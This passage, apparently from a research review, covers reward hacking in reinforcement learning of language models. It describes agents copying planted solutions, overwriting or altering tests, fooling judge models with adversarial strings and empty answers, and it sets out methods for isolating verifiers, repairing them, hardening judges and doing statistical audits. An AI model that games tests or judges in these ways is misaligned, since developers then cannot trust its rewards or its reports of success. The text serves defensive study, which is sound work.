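| Do not read the "admin" folder | 0% | 16.3% |

The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent used a planted exploit. The vague warning is the most realistic of these conditions, because a developer can't warn against an exploit nobody has found. This warning roughly halved the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol but did not reduce it for Gemini.

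The log has no false alarms about whether an agent opened a file, but it misses every exploit that Roth and colleagues didn't plant. The rates are also weak evidence about other kinds of cheating. Roth and colleagues compared four models, and GLM-5.2 used the planted files most often but cheated least on a benchmark where the tests contradict the instructions.

Roth and colleagues evaluated only finished models. If a folder containing a planted solution were used in training, a policy that copied the solution would earn the reward. It would be safer to plant the files only in separate test tasks and run the policy on those tasks at intervals during training.

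### Testing the repair

A test written to block a successful attack can itself be wrong. Rajan had a language model write such tests, then ran them on the reference solutions. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) wrongly rejected the reference solution. One required a function to decode special characters when it was supposed to encode them. In a sample of eight tests, six were defective, and a judge model had approved all six because it read the tests without running them.

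Rajan then discarded any test that rejected the reference solution and asked the model for another. The first version of the paper reported that this loop repaired 9 of 11 tasks. But Rajan had run the new tests only on the correct patches and had relied on the judge to decide whether they would block the wrong ones. When he ran them on the wrong patches, only one of seven claimed repairs worked. He also found two faults in the software that ran the repairs, so the exact percentages are less certain than the individual bugs.

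A repaired verifier must therefore at least be run on the reference solution, which it should still accept, and on the exploit, which it should now reject. Accepting the reference solution is only weak evidence that it will accept other correct solutions. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) adds three safeguards. A model reviewed each repair for changes to the task's meaning, the repaired verifier had to accept a collection of earlier honest solutions, and an agent that hadn't seen those solutions had to solve the task from scratch.

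The verifier was first isolated from the agent, and only the files that needed grading were copied to it, which stops an agent from overwriting the tests directly. GPT-5.6 Luna then attacked and repaired 102 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench. The table shows the results against a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.

| Version of the tasks | Ordinary attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed | Attacks that succeed when the attacker can read the verifier |
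|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Verifier isolated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Isolated, then one repair without safeguards | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Isolated, then one repair with safeguards | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Isolated, then repeated attacks and repairs with safeguards | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

The single repair without safeguards blocked more attacks than the one with them, but it also rejected many more ordinary attempts. A developer who measured only blocked attacks would have chosen the worse repair. In training, rejecting that many ordinary attempts could make the remaining exploits more rewarding by comparison.

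Retraining a judge can also make it easier to fool. *AdvJudge-Zero* retrained Omni-Judge on some of the strings its search had found, then tested it on strings from other model families. Before retraining, at least one of the test strings fooled the judge on 30.4% of questions. Retraining on the ten strings that had fooled it most often raised this to 98.2%, while retraining on ten strings spread across nine types of exploit lowered it to 4.0%. Both retrained judges still accepted every correct answer, so a test on correct answers alone would not have shown the difference.

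### Attacking again

Repeating the attack after each repair worked better than collecting many attacks first and repairing once. In one task, the agent had to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library. Isolating the verifier didn't protect it at first, because the system copied the agent's whole working folder to it, including altered tests. After the first repair, the system copied only the file the agent was supposed to edit, so later attacks had to target other weaknesses.

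The final verifiers still had serious flaws. An attacker that could read their code succeeded in 63.1% of attempts. A policy in training normally can't read the verifier's code, but it gets feedback on thousands of attempts, and the attackers in this test had no such feedback. So neither attack rate predicts what exploits a policy would find in training.

A judge that has learned to reject known exploits also needs to be tested against new ones. Held-out strings fooled the retrained Qwen3-30B on only 0.4% of questions. The researchers then repeated the search on two other models with a new random seed and found 3,954 new strings. On 10.25% of questions, at least one of these strings fooled the judge. Across four retrained judges, this figure ranged from 8.75% to 31%.

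Part of that increase comes from trying so many strings, most of which may work rarely or never. But the method of attack clearly matters. When the researchers searched the retrained Qwen3-30B's own predictions instead, none of the 807 strings they tried worked. Anyone who ran only that search would have thought the judge was secure.

### What a clean audit shows

Suppose a verifier accepts none of n independent wrong responses. The highest acceptance rate that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is

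1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Huang and colleagues tested each kind of fake answer on 471 problems. If a judge accepted no fake answers of one kind, its true acceptance rate for that kind could still be about 0.64%. A training run of 300 steps with 256 responses per step produces 76,800 responses. If all of them used that kind of fake answer, the judge could accept about 490 at that rate.

For a single known exploit, this is fairly reassuring. Even if every response used the exploit, it would earn at most 1.6 rewards per step, less than the 1.92 earned by the weakest exploit that took hold in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. But their threshold may not apply to other policies, and the audit problems must resemble the training problems. For example, if a judge accepts "{" only when the answer is a set, an audit with no set answers would miss the exploit.

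A clean audit provides much less evidence about exploits that nobody has thought of. Suppose the 471 responses are instead a random sample of the policy's output, and the policy uses some unknown exploit once in every 10,000 responses. The sample has only a 4.6% chance of containing the exploit, but the training run would contain it about eight times even if it never became more common. A sample would need about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of including it.

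The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which eight responses to the same problem are not. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of answer matchers in which errors within groups of eight had a correlation of 0.53. That much correlation would divide the effective sample size by 1 + 7 × 0.53, or about 4.7. The 471 responses would then be worth about 100 independent ones, and the upper limit would rise to about 3%.

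Testing each task a few times gives even weaker evidence about that task. Zeng and colleagues report that Opus 5 could originally exploit 295 tasks, and that 201 of these resisted three attacks each after hardening. For any one of those 201 tasks, three failed attacks are consistent with an attack success rate as high as 63%.

### Running a short pilot

*AdvJudge-Zero* is a good model for a pilot. The researchers trained a half-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on 500 MATH problems, using Qwen3-30B as the judge. They ran ten seeds with the original judge and ten with the retrained one. Each run produced 8,000 responses and counted as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of them. They then repeated the experiment on grade-school problems.

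| Problems | Judge | Collapsed runs | Median wrong responses accepted per run | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Original | 5 of 10 | 168 | 15.4% |
| MATH | Retrained | 0 of 10 | 40 | 19.0% |
| Grade-school | Original | 3 of 10 | 86 | 6.2% |
| Grade-school | Retrained | 0 of 10 | 17 | 12.8% |

Retraining prevented all eight collapses. It also blocked empty responses, an exploit the search had not found, which made up 88% of the wrong responses the original judge accepted. The oracle was crude, since it counted a response as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it, but that can't explain so large a difference between the judges.

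This experiment replaced one judge with another. A pilot for an added check should instead compare runs with and without the check, using the same problems and seeds and an oracle from a different model family. The newly rewarded failure rate is worth reporting alongside the overall cheating rate. If the check gives partial credit, measuring its selection error can rule out a bad one without training.

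A problem can easily go unnoticed with only a few seeds. If half of all runs would collapse, three runs have a one-in-eight chance of showing no collapse. If 30% would collapse, the chance is about one in three. Even ten clean runs are consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 26%. Counting wrongly accepted responses is more sensitive than counting collapses, because even runs that don't collapse can contain them.

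The pilot should use the policy the developer intends to train. When the researchers repeated the MATH experiment with a 7-billion-parameter policy and the original judge, the three runs had 96, 164 and 191 false positives, so none met their definition of a collapse. The larger policy could solve more of the problems. Including some problems the policy rarely solves makes an exploit more likely to appear early, as happened in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

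A short pilot can't rule out a late failure. Huang and colleagues' policy had produced more than 400 times as many responses as one of these runs before it collapsed. A check that passes a pilot therefore still needs monitoring, though failing one can justify rejecting it.

Of the methods described here, judge hardening has the strongest evidence from training runs, though only for mathematics and one main pairing of policy and judge. Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure also predicted the results of real training runs, but they had planted the exploits themselves. Ray, Rajan, Zeng and colleagues, and Roth and colleagues tested their methods without training a language model on the resulting rewards. Gupta and Joshi found that only seven of the 58 studies they surveyed had tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning.

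### Auditing during training

*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of AI agents, describes audits before and throughout a real training run. The developers checked their environments in advance, but still had to make 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments once training began. Some environments leaked the answers. One revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct fix in the project's version history. The report has no comparison run without the fixes, so it can't show how much cheating they prevented.

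Every exploit found this way can become a permanent test for later versions of the verifier. Adding more judges is less reliable, because they often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models was worth only about two independent votes.

It may work better to give the graders different jobs. One could score every response and another could look for known exploits. A slower and more expensive grader would then settle disagreements and check a random sample of the cases where the other two agreed. Without that sample, it would never see a cheat that fooled both. If 2% of responses used such a cheat and the expensive grader checked 1% of the 256 responses in each step, it would see the cheat about once every 20 steps. This arrangement is only a proposal, and the expensive grader could have exploitable errors too.

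Audits are easier to compare when researchers report the same things. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the verifier's exact version and settings, along with both of its error rates, measured on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. They cite an experiment outside reinforcement learning in which the share of wrong answers that a verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them got stronger.

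Under their protocol, researchers should also report an oracle score beside the training reward, results from both the best and the final checkpoint, and some measure of variation between seeds. They should test more than one model family, because 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model. They should also publish the verifier's individual verdicts, so that others can look for errors the original audit missed.
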